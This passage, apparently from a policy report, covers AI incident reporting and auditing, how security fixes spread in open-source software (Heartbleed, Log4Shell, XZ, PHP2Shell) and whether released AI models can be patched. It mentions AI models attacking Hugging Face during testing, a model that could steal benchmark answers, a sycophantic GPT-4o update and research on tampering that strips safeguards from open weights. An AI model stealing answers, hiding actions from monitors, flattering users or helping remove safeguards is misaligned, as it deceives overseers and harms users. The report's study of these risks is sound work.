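| Internet scans | Servers that accept connections from strangers | Servers behind a firewall |
| Victims' logs | What an attacker did | Often, which model the attacker used |

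Cloud hosts have the most useful records, but they may have promised not to read customers' requests, and some have little reason to check. Download records are a poor measure of use, but they help an overseer judge how far a dangerous model might have spread.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that scans had found about 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for using open models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the owners of these servers had changed the settings, perhaps without understanding the risk. An attacker who takes basic precautions would not appear in such a scan, so scans are better for finding careless users, whose machines others might hijack, than for finding dangerous users.

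Without a provider, overseers lose records of how a model was used, and the attack on Hugging Face shows why those records matter. For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public did not know which model had been responsible. OpenAI could identify it because it had run the models and kept records. If a criminal had used an open-weight model on rented machines, no developer would have had such records, and Hugging Face might never have learned which model it was. Investigators might still have traced the criminal through payments or the rented machines, as they do with other cyberattacks, but they would have had no log of what the criminal asked the model to do.

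### Can the law open up closed models?

Governments could try to combine a closed developer's records with the independence of outside researchers by requiring companies to report incidents and admit auditors.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face qualified as a serious incident and that OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, but warns that the law may not cover future incidents. For example, the Act generally excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so a company might argue that it need not report an attack by an unreleased prototype.

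A bill in the US Congress has a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, is mainly about shutting models down, but it would also make large developers report certain events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, these include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Developers would have to report these events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning outside planned attempts to find a model's faults. The sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but that attack began in such a test.

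Australia has agreed to consider mandatory AI safety reporting but has not yet committed to a law, despite headlines suggesting it has gone further. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

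In the Medicare case, a legal duty to report within a few days could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. A strict deadline might even discourage companies from looking for breaches, unless the law also required them to monitor their internal models. The last nine days were the Australian government's delay, and a proper channel for urgent reports would have been enough to shorten them.

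Auditors could check whether a company is monitoring its models properly if they can see the full records. The published results of many AI agent tests show only whether the agent passed or failed, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that shortcuts can raise or lower such scores. In ExploitGym, for example, a model that stole the answers could have received a high score, and only the log would have shown how it got them.

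The AI Act gives European officials some of the powers they would need. They can evaluate a general-purpose model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts could learn what nobody can learn from published weights, such as what the company knew about an incident and when. They would need to be able to choose which dates and systems to examine, which METR could not do, and to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

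Even strong auditing powers would not fully replace open weights. Soligo and colleagues could study their question without persuading an official that it was worth asking, and anyone who doubts their answer can repeat the experiment. An official audit usually involves a few experts under confidentiality rules, so other researchers must take much of it on trust. An audit is probably better for investigating a known incident or a company's conduct, but open weights are better for finding problems that neither the company nor its regulator has thought to look for.

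Audits also depend on continued political support. A later government could narrow the auditors' powers or cut their budget, and outsiders would again know only what the company chose to disclose. Researchers who already have a model's weights could keep studying that model, but not closed models released later.

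## How quickly do security fixes reach users of open-source software?

Researchers with a model's weights can find and publish a flaw, but users are no safer until a fix reaches the copies they run. Open-source software has had this problem for decades, because its developers cannot change the copies on other people's machines. Its record is a useful starting point for understanding models, though weights may behave differently.

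A security fix depends on several groups of people before it reaches users. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it privately to the project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code. The maintainers write a fix, publish a new release and tell the public. Most programs contain code from other projects, so developers whose programs use the affected code then have to adopt the new release. Finally, whoever runs those programs has to install the updated versions.

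Any of these people can delay a fix. Delays matter most after the public notice, because attackers can then compare the old code with the new and see exactly what the maintainers changed. Few attackers know about the flaw before then.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In March 2012 it gained a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message, states its length and asks for it back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, including passwords and secret keys.

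The Heartbleed flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when a Google engineer found it on 21 March 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs what happened next. Google fixed its own servers the same day but did not tell OpenSSL until 1 April. A security company found the flaw independently on 2 April, and OpenSSL published a fixed release and a warning on 7 April. A few large companies, such as CloudFlare and Akamai, had been able to patch early. Ubuntu and Cisco learned of the flaw only when it became public, which delayed the fix for their users.

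Estimates of how many sites were exposed vary widely. Durumeric and colleagues put the figure at 24 to 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular. Only five of the top hundred sites were still vulnerable 22 hours after the announcement, and none were after 48 hours. Across the million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after 48 hours. Most of the later repairs came within two weeks. Progress then nearly stopped, and 3.1% were still vulnerable on 4 June. The first attempted attack that the researchers recorded came 21 and a half hours after the announcement.

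A handful of companies accounted for much of the delay. Two days after the announcement, ten networks, most run by hosting or cloud companies, contained more than half of all vulnerable servers. When a few of these companies patched their machines in late April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

#### Does it help to tell people?

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether direct warnings would get the remaining vulnerable machines patched sooner. They left out printers, cameras and similar devices, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines they had found, because the owners probably had no way to patch many of them. They also left out about 30,000 machines registered to Amazon and about 30,000 registered to RIPE, which hands out internet addresses in Europe, because neither organisation managed the machines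 directly. They randomly divided the email contacts for the remaining machines, about 150,000 in all, into two groups and wrote to one group nine days before the other.

After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts who had received a warning had started patching, compared with 26.8% of those who had not. Contacts were assigned to the two groups at random, so the warning almost certainly caused this 47% increase. However, a contact counted as patching once it had fixed a single machine, so the share of machines fixed may have been much lower. Both groups later reached about 57%.

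All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, so ignorance does not seem to have been the main obstacle to patching. They most often said that someone else controlled the machines or that their own checks had missed them.

#### The second half of the repair

A site proves its identity with a certificate tied to a secret key. If an attacker had already copied the key, installing the new OpenSSL was not enough. The site's owner also needed a new key and certificate, and had to revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop trusting it.

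Few owners did all this. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, found that after three weeks owners had replaced only 27% of the exposed certificates and revoked only 13%. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were doing much of the work by hand. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did reused the old key, so the replacement gained them nothing.

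Patching a server stopped the leak, but an attacker might already have taken its key. Since nobody could tell whether that had happened, owners who had patched had less reason to hurry to replace the key. A count of patched servers therefore overstated how many sites had recovered.

### Log4Shell and code inside other code

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text. Many developers did not know that their programs contained Log4j, because another library had brought it in. Engineers at Google counted more than 35,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java code, and most of them used Log4j only indirectly. Such a package often has to wait for each library between it and Log4j to publish an update.

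The first responses were fast. *Drop it All or Pick it Up?* (Maeprasart, Ouni and Kula, 2024) studied 53 projects and found a median of 4.9 days from the advisory to a proposed fix, and about six days until the project accepted it. But the data end on 27 December, 17 days after the advisory, so they exclude projects that took longer.

Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) followed packages for longer in *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats*, and report that 73% had moved to a safe version within three months of its release and 95% within a year. These percentages appear to cover only the 2,210 packages that they saw update, out of 10,650 that had used Log4j at some point. Many of the others may have been abandoned or had no need to update, so the share of packages needing the fix that received it within a year could be close to 95% or far lower.

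#### Where the months go

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on flaws that don't make headlines. It traced 832 vulnerabilities in Java libraries from the original fix to the projects that used the libraries.

In about 82% of the cases with complete dates, the maintainers had published a fixed release before the flaw appeared in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. In the other 18%, users could read about the flaw but had no fixed release to install, and the wait lasted from days to more than four months. Maintainers did not consistently release fixes faster for more severe flaws.

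Even when a fix was available, most projects were slow to adopt it. Of the 1,677 adoptions that Hasan and colleagues could date, 85% came after the public notice, and half of these came more than 88 days after it. Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update. Once someone did, projects usually accepted it within days. Only 7% of the proposals the researchers sampled mentioned the vulnerability. The others were routine updates that happened to include the fix.

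Automation makes a big difference to how quickly security fixes reach users. Dependabot, a tool on the code-hosting site GitHub, can propose an update whenever a library has a known vulnerability or a new version.

| Dependabot at the time of adoption | Adoptions | Median delay after the fixed release | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of it | 993 | 110.6 days | 53% |
| Security updates only | 542 | 73.2 days | 47% |
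| All new versions | 142 | 10.4 days | 31% |

A project that takes every new version may get a fix before anyone has publicly identified the flaw, whereas one that waits for security alerts cannot act until then. The table does not prove that the tool saves 100 days, because developers who turn on automatic updates are probably more careful in other ways, and some of the slow adoptions may date from before Dependabot appeared in 2017. The researchers could date adoptions for only 4% of the 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library. The medians exclude projects that never updated, so the typical delay is probably longer than any of them.

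### When a manufacturer stands in the way

Sometimes users are willing to install a fix but cannot get it. Google publishes the source code of Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. But in 2015, a fix usually had to go from Google to the phone's manufacturer, which adapted it to each model, and often to the mobile network for approval.

Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of the University of Cambridge studied data from about 20,400 phones whose owners had installed a research app. On average, 87.7% of the phones were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical vulnerabilities, and a phone received only 1.26 updates a year. The researchers identified manufacturers as the main bottleneck. A manufacturer earns its money when it sells a phone and gains little from updating a two-year-old one. Buyers had no easy way to compare manufacturers, so they could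 hardly penalise those that were slow to provide updates.

Anyone could read Android's code and write a repair, but most owners could not put that repair on their phones.

### When a maintainer is the attacker

Fast updates protect users only if users can trust whoever publishes them. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools found in most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained about the slow pace and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases.

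In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of the compression software XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could give its owner control of many Linux servers. Part of the backdoor was disguised as test data, and the script that activated it was in the download package but not in the public code repository, where reviewers were more likely to look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He traced the cause and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the release.

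The main stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the compromised release of XZ. The people most at risk used test versions or installed new releases immediately. Slower users were safer in this case, which supports a short delay and some checks before automatic installation, but not the months that ordinary fixes take.

The XZ case supports both sides of the argument about openness. An attacker could gain control of an important project by doing unpaid work for it, and nobody who reviewed the code caught the backdoor. But Freund could investigate a slow login without asking a company for permission, and within hours other people could check his findings.

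### Does openness make software safer?

Heartbleed and XZ show that flaws in public code can go unnoticed, since a project can have millions of users and almost no reviewers. The best-known argument for openness, from programmer Eric Raymond's 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." People often take this to mean that someone will notice every flaw, but that requires enough people to review the code.

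Raymond's own, more modest explanation was that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly understand almost any problem and see how to fix it. This applies once a problem has become apparent. Heartbleed fits it fairly well, because the repair only had to add a check on the length of the message. But a security flaw may show no symptoms until an attacker uses it.

#### Anderson's equivalence argument

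The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from a result in software reliability research that flaws in a large system with many of them become harder to find as testers spend more time finding and removing them. After *t* hours of testing, further flaws turn up at a rate of *K*/*t* per hour, where *K* is a constant.

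Take *K* = 1 and an open system that testers have examined for 1,000 hours. An attacker can expect to search for about 1,000 hours to find a flaw they missed. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes everybody's search ten times less productive. The testers' 1,000 hours achieve only as much as 100 hours did before, so they leave more flaws behind, and an attacker with the source code would need just 100 hours to find one. But the attacker doesn't have the source code either, so the search takes ten times as long, which is 1,000 hours again. In general, if secrecy slows every search by a factor of *λ*, the attacker's rate of success is

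(*λK*/*t*) × (1/*λ*) = *K*/*t*,

and *λ* cancels out.

Anderson used the result to direct attention to the ways real systems can depart from the ideal and break the symmetry between open and closed. A closed developer's own testers can read the source code while attackers cannot, which favours closed systems. Open projects may attract outside testers who would not bother with a closed one, which favours open systems. A company that suffers little when its customers are attacked may also leave known flaws unfixed until somebody makes them public.

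The calculation also treats a flaw as gone once testers have found it, but Heartbleed and the Java studies show that flaws can remain in users' systems long after they are found. If a fix takes three months to reach most users, publishing it gives attackers a description of the flaw three months before most users are protected. If testers find flaws equally quickly in two systems, the one whose fixes spread faster will be safer.

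#### Who fixes flaws faster?

Studies disagree about whether open-source developers publish fixes faster. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found in 2010 that open-source developers published patches sooner than closed-source developers. Their larger finding was that a patch became about two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment once the flaw was public. Guido Schryen compared 17 widely used packages in 2011 and found no significant difference in patching between open and closed software, and that the particular developer's policy mattered more.

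Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in popular products, has published its records for 2019 to 2021. Linux developers fixed the flaws it reported in 25 days on average, compared with 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. These figures suggest that open-source developers fix flaws faster, but only 24 of the flaws were in Linux, and all the developers knew that the team would normally publish the details after 90 days.

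All three studies also measure only the time until the developer publishes a fix. Microsoft can then send its fix to most Windows computers automatically. A Linux fix may still have to pass through a distributor and a device manufacturer, so an open project can publish a fix sooner and still have it reach users later. The evidence shows at best a modest advantage for open projects in fixing flaws, and no reliable advantage in getting the fixes to users.

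### What AI changed in 2026

Open-source maintainers were already struggling to fix flaws quickly when AI tools began to find large numbers of them. A 2022 report by the Linux Foundation and the security company Snyk found that the average time to fix a vulnerability in an open-source project had risen from 49 days in 2018 to 110 days in 2021.

At first the AI reports were mostly a nuisance. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because so many people were sending him AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Within months he was getting fewer worthless reports but many more good ones, which took even more of his time because he could not dismiss them.

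The same shift shows up across the industry. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 vulnerabilities added to the international CVE catalogue in 2026 by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. This count does not measure how serious the vulnerabilities are. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes record use of GitHub's private channel for reporting flaws. AI is probably a large part of the explanation for this shift. Most of the people who handle vulnerability reports for open-source projects are unpaid.

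In a pilot, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried to reduce the burden on maintainers by checking AI findings before sending them on. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how seven researchers confirmed each flaw and suggested a repair, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had appeared in an official release.

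These projects had unusually good help, yet 85 of the 99 flaws were still in the latest version that an ordinary user could install. More fixes may have come out since. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, told GitHub that the difficulty now is fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixes depend on how much time the maintainers have. A maintainer of ImageMagick, another of the six, said that reading and understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours to read, before any repairs.

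#### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger take over a server. In one, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that ran out of memory at a specific moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid.

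An outside audit had found this flaw in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports why nobody fixed it. Every solution had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team made decisions by consensus. Few people understood that part of the code, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a full attack, so the work kept stopping and starting. Constantin (2026) takes her title, *A structural failure*, from the foundation's own description of the delay.

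In 2026, researchers used AI to work out the attack. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, quotes the security company Wiz as saying that the necessary chain of steps was at the edge of what human researchers could achieve and that AI models had "substantially reduced that barrier". Leaving the flaw alone had been defensible as long as nobody could exploit it. Many other projects have probably made similar decisions about flaws that AI tools can now exploit.

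According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), the researchers and the foundation kept the attack secret while they spent months getting the fix to the largest web hosts before the public release, and the secrecy mostly held. This worked because a small number of hosts run a large share of the world's websites, which is also why a few companies had mattered so much in the Heartbleed clean-up.

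Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. For Heartbleed, researchers who searched their network records found no attempts before the flaw was announced.

The head start also caused a dispute about secrecy. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the agreement by shipping the fix early. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. Amazon later said it had seen some attacks before the release, so the danger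 was real, but this does not show that shipping early protected more people than it exposed.

Some companies and governments shut down their own sites rather than wait, as Greig (2026) describes in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. Others relied on filters that block suspicious requests before they reach PHP. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) says the company had such a filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. A filter can be quicker than a fix because the security company can install it for all its customers at once, but it stops only the attacks it recognises.

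The mass break-ins many people feared had not happened by the end of October. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, saw attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days but no mass exploitation, because no public attack yet worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. The secrecy gave the large hosts time to patch, and everyone else had time because the flaw was hard to exploit. A flaw that was easier to exploit would have been much more dangerous to the many independent servers that were still unpatched.

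### What has made fixes faster, and how long did it take?

Over nearly forty years, companies, universities and charities have built institutions to deal with particular delays:

| Institution | Delay it reduces | Began | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Developers who ignore private reports | 1988 | Normally published flaws after 45 days, from 2000 |
| CVE catalogue | Confusion about which flaw a notice means | 1999 | About 100,000 new entries expected in 2026 |
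| Android's monthly security fixes | Manufacturers that hold up repairs | 2015 | Google could update some system parts directly from 2019 |
| Let's Encrypt | Replacing certificates by hand | 2015 | A billion certificates issued by 2020 |
| Dependabot | Projects that overlook new releases | 2017 | Proposing all new versions in 8.5% of the adoptions Hasan and colleagues dated |
| GitHub's private reporting | Finders who cannot reach maintainers safely | 2022 | Record use in 2026, according to Evans |

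Most of these measures took years to have much effect. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted its 45-day deadline twelve years after it was founded. Arora and his co-authors found that publicity speeds up patches, which suggests that the deadline was worth having. Android had been on sale for seven years before Google began monthly fixes, and for eleven before Google could deliver some fixes without going through manufacturers. Dependabot spread quickly by comparison. Of the projects that Hasan and colleagues studied, 78% used it at some point, though far fewer had switched on the setting associated with the shortest delays.

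Money for maintainers has been harder to sustain. Technology companies set up a fund for neglected open-source projects within weeks of Heartbleed. Twelve years later, PHP's security still depended on "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors" (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) argues that the companies that rely on such projects should contribute both money and staff. But each company has a reason to let the others contribute, since it gets the repairs either way.

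None of these institutions does much for software versions that developers no longer support. The October flaws affect every version of PHP since 5.4, which came out in 2012, but the project no longer fixes version 8.1 or anything older. Site owners who run those versions have to move to a newer one, which may break their programs, or find someone else to fix the old one.

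## Can a released AI model be patched?

OpenSSL's developers repaired Heartbleed by adding a check on the length of a message. The developers of an AI model have no such line to correct, because nobody wrote the billions of weights that produce its behaviour. They can still change what the model does, in four main ways:

| Kind of patch | What the developer does | What someone with a downloaded copy can do |
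|---|---|---|
| Further training | Adjusts the weights using examples of better answers | Keep the old weights, or train the change away |
| Filter | Adds a program that checks requests or answers | Switch it off |
| Changed instruction | Rewrites the standing text that goes to the model with each request | Delete it |
| Replacement | Moves to another version of the model | Keep using the old one |

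Filters are still worth publishing with open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that filters prevent some accidental misuse, deter unskilled abusers and give deployers a basis for their own safeguards.

### Why is it hard to fix one thing in a model?

A model's developer can see bad answers but rarely knows which weights or training examples are responsible, whereas a programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually explain how it causes the problem and predict what a correction will do. Training the model further on better answers shifts many weights at once, including some that other abilities depend on.

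The unwanted ability may also survive the patch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. Later training mostly makes those abilities usable. A model trained to refuse a question may therefore still be able to answer it.

Attempts to change what a model knows can go wrong. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) rewrote biology papers to contain false information and added them to the last part of pretraining, hoping to give models false beliefs about dangerous biology. The models often scored higher on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Casper and colleagues write that editing a single belief can also disturb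 related beliefs or fail to carry over to new situations.

Outsiders have less information than the developer about how to repair a released model. Anyone can read the code of Linux, work out what a repair would do and propose it to the maintainers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that nobody can do this confidently with a model's weights alone, because the training data is missing. They conclude that a deployer who finds a flaw may have to ask the original developer for help, much like a customer of a closed model. This slightly overstates how much outsiders depend on the developer, since Soligo and colleagues needed only Qwen's weights to find and suppress a pattern behind harmful answers.

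### How OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model

A closed developer can patch a model for all its users without any effort on their part, but it can spread a mistake just as easily. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

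OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

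By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, starting with free users and then moving to paying users. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

Neither repair required OpenAI to find the cause. Reverting to an earlier version worked because the company had a recent one without the fault. Reverting would not help if researchers discovered a dangerous ability months after release and the earlier versions had it too.

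Deployers of an open-weight model would have avoided the mistake unless they chose to install the update, much as people who were slow to update avoided the XZ backdoor. They could also have tested the new version on their own work first. But those who did install it might have kept it for months, whereas ChatGPT users didn't have to do anything to get rid of it.

### How does a fix travel through open weights?

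Suppose a developer learns that its open-weight model writes insecure code, trains the fault away and publishes corrected weights. Cloud firms can replace the copies they host, but everyone else has to notice the new version, check that their prompts still work with it and install it.

A deployer who watches only one of a model's pages could miss a correction posted on another. Developers often keep a model's weights on Hugging Face and the related code on GitHub. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes updates that appear on one site well before the other, and variants of the same model that change independently.

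Derivatives do not inherit the fix, because each contains an altered copy of the old weights. The maker of a fine-tuned model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and test the result. Anyone who has compressed that model has to wait for the new version and then compress it again, just as maintainers of Java packages had to wait for updates to each library between their package and Log4j. Nobel and colleagues call this a heavy and continuing burden. Repeating the fine-tuning may also accidentally weaken the fix, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often fail to reveal such damage.

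#### How often do deployers change models?

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measurement in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*. They followed 323 open-source GitHub projects that use downloaded models, covering 4,988 releases. For 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, they compared changes in the models with changes in ordinary software libraries.

| | Models | Software libraries |
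|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 14% | 38% |
| Share of changes that added one | 89% | 38% |
| Share that removed one | 8% | 23% |
| Share that replaced one with another | 3% | Under 1% |
| Share that moved to a new version | Not counted | 39% |

Projects mostly added new models and kept the old ones. Developers replaced one model with another in only 5% of the series of releases. They gave reasons for 328 of the changes, most often that they wanted a new function or needed another model for testing. Just four were responses to poor or inconsistent output.

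These figures do not show how quickly a security fix would spread, because hardly any of the changes were fixes. The projects were active and written in Python, and many used small models. BERT, which Google published in 2018, was the model added most often. Banyongrakkul and colleagues also identified models by name. If a model's developer put corrected weights under the old name, a project that downloaded them again would get the fix without any recorded change, so projects may update more often than the table suggests.

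Still, users replace hosted models much faster. Among Vercel's customers, traffic to a given model halves in about six weeks. A project that runs its own model has to download and test another before it can switch, and has little reason to do so while the old one still works. Many copies of an open-weight model are therefore likely to stay in use long after its developer publishes a correction.

### How long do safeguards in open weights last?

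Anyone who has the weights can remove a safeguard on purpose, usually at little cost.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five with extra defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the models complied. It selected results in which a model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous. Among these, every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74. The scores measure willingness to help and do not show that the help would work.

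Researchers who invent defences against tampering often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams test them, even the best fail within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The inventors may have tried fewer kinds of tampering than a determined opponent would. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

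#### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the training text, since a model cannot output what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. In another version, a small model rechecked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

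The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology that might help someone make a weapon, and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose defences had been added after pretraining.

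Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly weakened the defences added later. A derivative model is therefore more likely to keep this gap in knowledge than a trained refusal, at least if its maker isn't interested in the dangerous subject.

Undoing the protection is cheap, even at 10,000 training steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a run takes nearly ten hours on a single advanced chip and costs about $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Those may be the main obstacles for a novice, but they would hardly stop a government or a well-funded laboratory.

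Maiwald's team also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good on others. Training on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for smaller ones.

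#### Can developers make the gap harder to fill?

Two other groups used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One of them, Rathi and Radford, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than any in these experiments.

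In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Size of model | After filtering alone | After filtering and suppression | Ratio |
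|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 521 million weights | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million weights | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training. Oddly, filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments used different filters and subjects, and Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien's team asked it questions. Neither figure reliably indicates how long a frontier model's safeguards would last.

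Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when given text containing the necessary information, such as a scientific paper. A defence added after pretraining reduced this problem, but no combination of defences they tested withstood both further training and supplied text. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for broad fields of knowledge and poorly for tendencies such as toxic language. It is unclear whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computers from knowledge of how to defend them, because the two overlap heavily.

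Filtering also has to happen before the model learns the material, so it cannot remove a dangerous ability that researchers discover only after release.

### When does the software analogy hold?

An unpatched server mostly endangers its owner and the people who rely on it, so the owner has a reason to update. Some flaws in models are similar, but others give the person running the model a reason to keep the old version.

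| Flaw in the model | Who is mainly at risk | Does whoever runs it want the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| It writes insecure code | The deployer and its customers | Yes |
| It contains a backdoor that a supplier hid | The deployer and its customers | Yes |
| It flatters users or encourages self-harm | The users | Usually |
| It helps strangers misuse a public chatbot | Other people, and the deployer's reputation | Usually |
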